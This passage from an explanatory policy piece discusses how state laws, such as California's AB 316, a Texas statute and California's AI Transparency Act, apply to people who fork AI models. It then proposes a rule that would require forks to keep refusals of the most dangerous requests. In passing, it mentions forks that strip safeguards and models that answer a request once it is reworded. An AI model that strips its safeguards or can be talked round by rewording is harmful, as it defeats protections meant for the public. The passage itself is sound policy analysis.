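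Some state laws do cover small forks. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm on its own. A victim would still have to identify the forker and prove that they were legally responsible, for example through negligence. Texas forbids people to develop or deploy AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, regardless of how much computing power the systems use. Someone who publishes a fork without safeguards and says it is for research could argue that they had no such intent.

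California's AI Transparency Act shows how a law could protect a particular safeguard in forks. It requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in their output. If a provider licenses its system to others, it must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark, and it must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. A 2025 amendment also bars hosting sites, starting in January 2027, from knowingly offering a generator for download if it doesn't add the marks.

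Legislators could write a similar rule for refusals of the most dangerous requests, with duties for the original developer, the forker and the host. This rule would be harder to apply. A hidden mark is either present or absent, but a model may refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another, so a host would need an agreed test and a passing score. The law would also have to define the most dangerous requests narrowly enough that a government couldn't use it against a fork like R1 1776.
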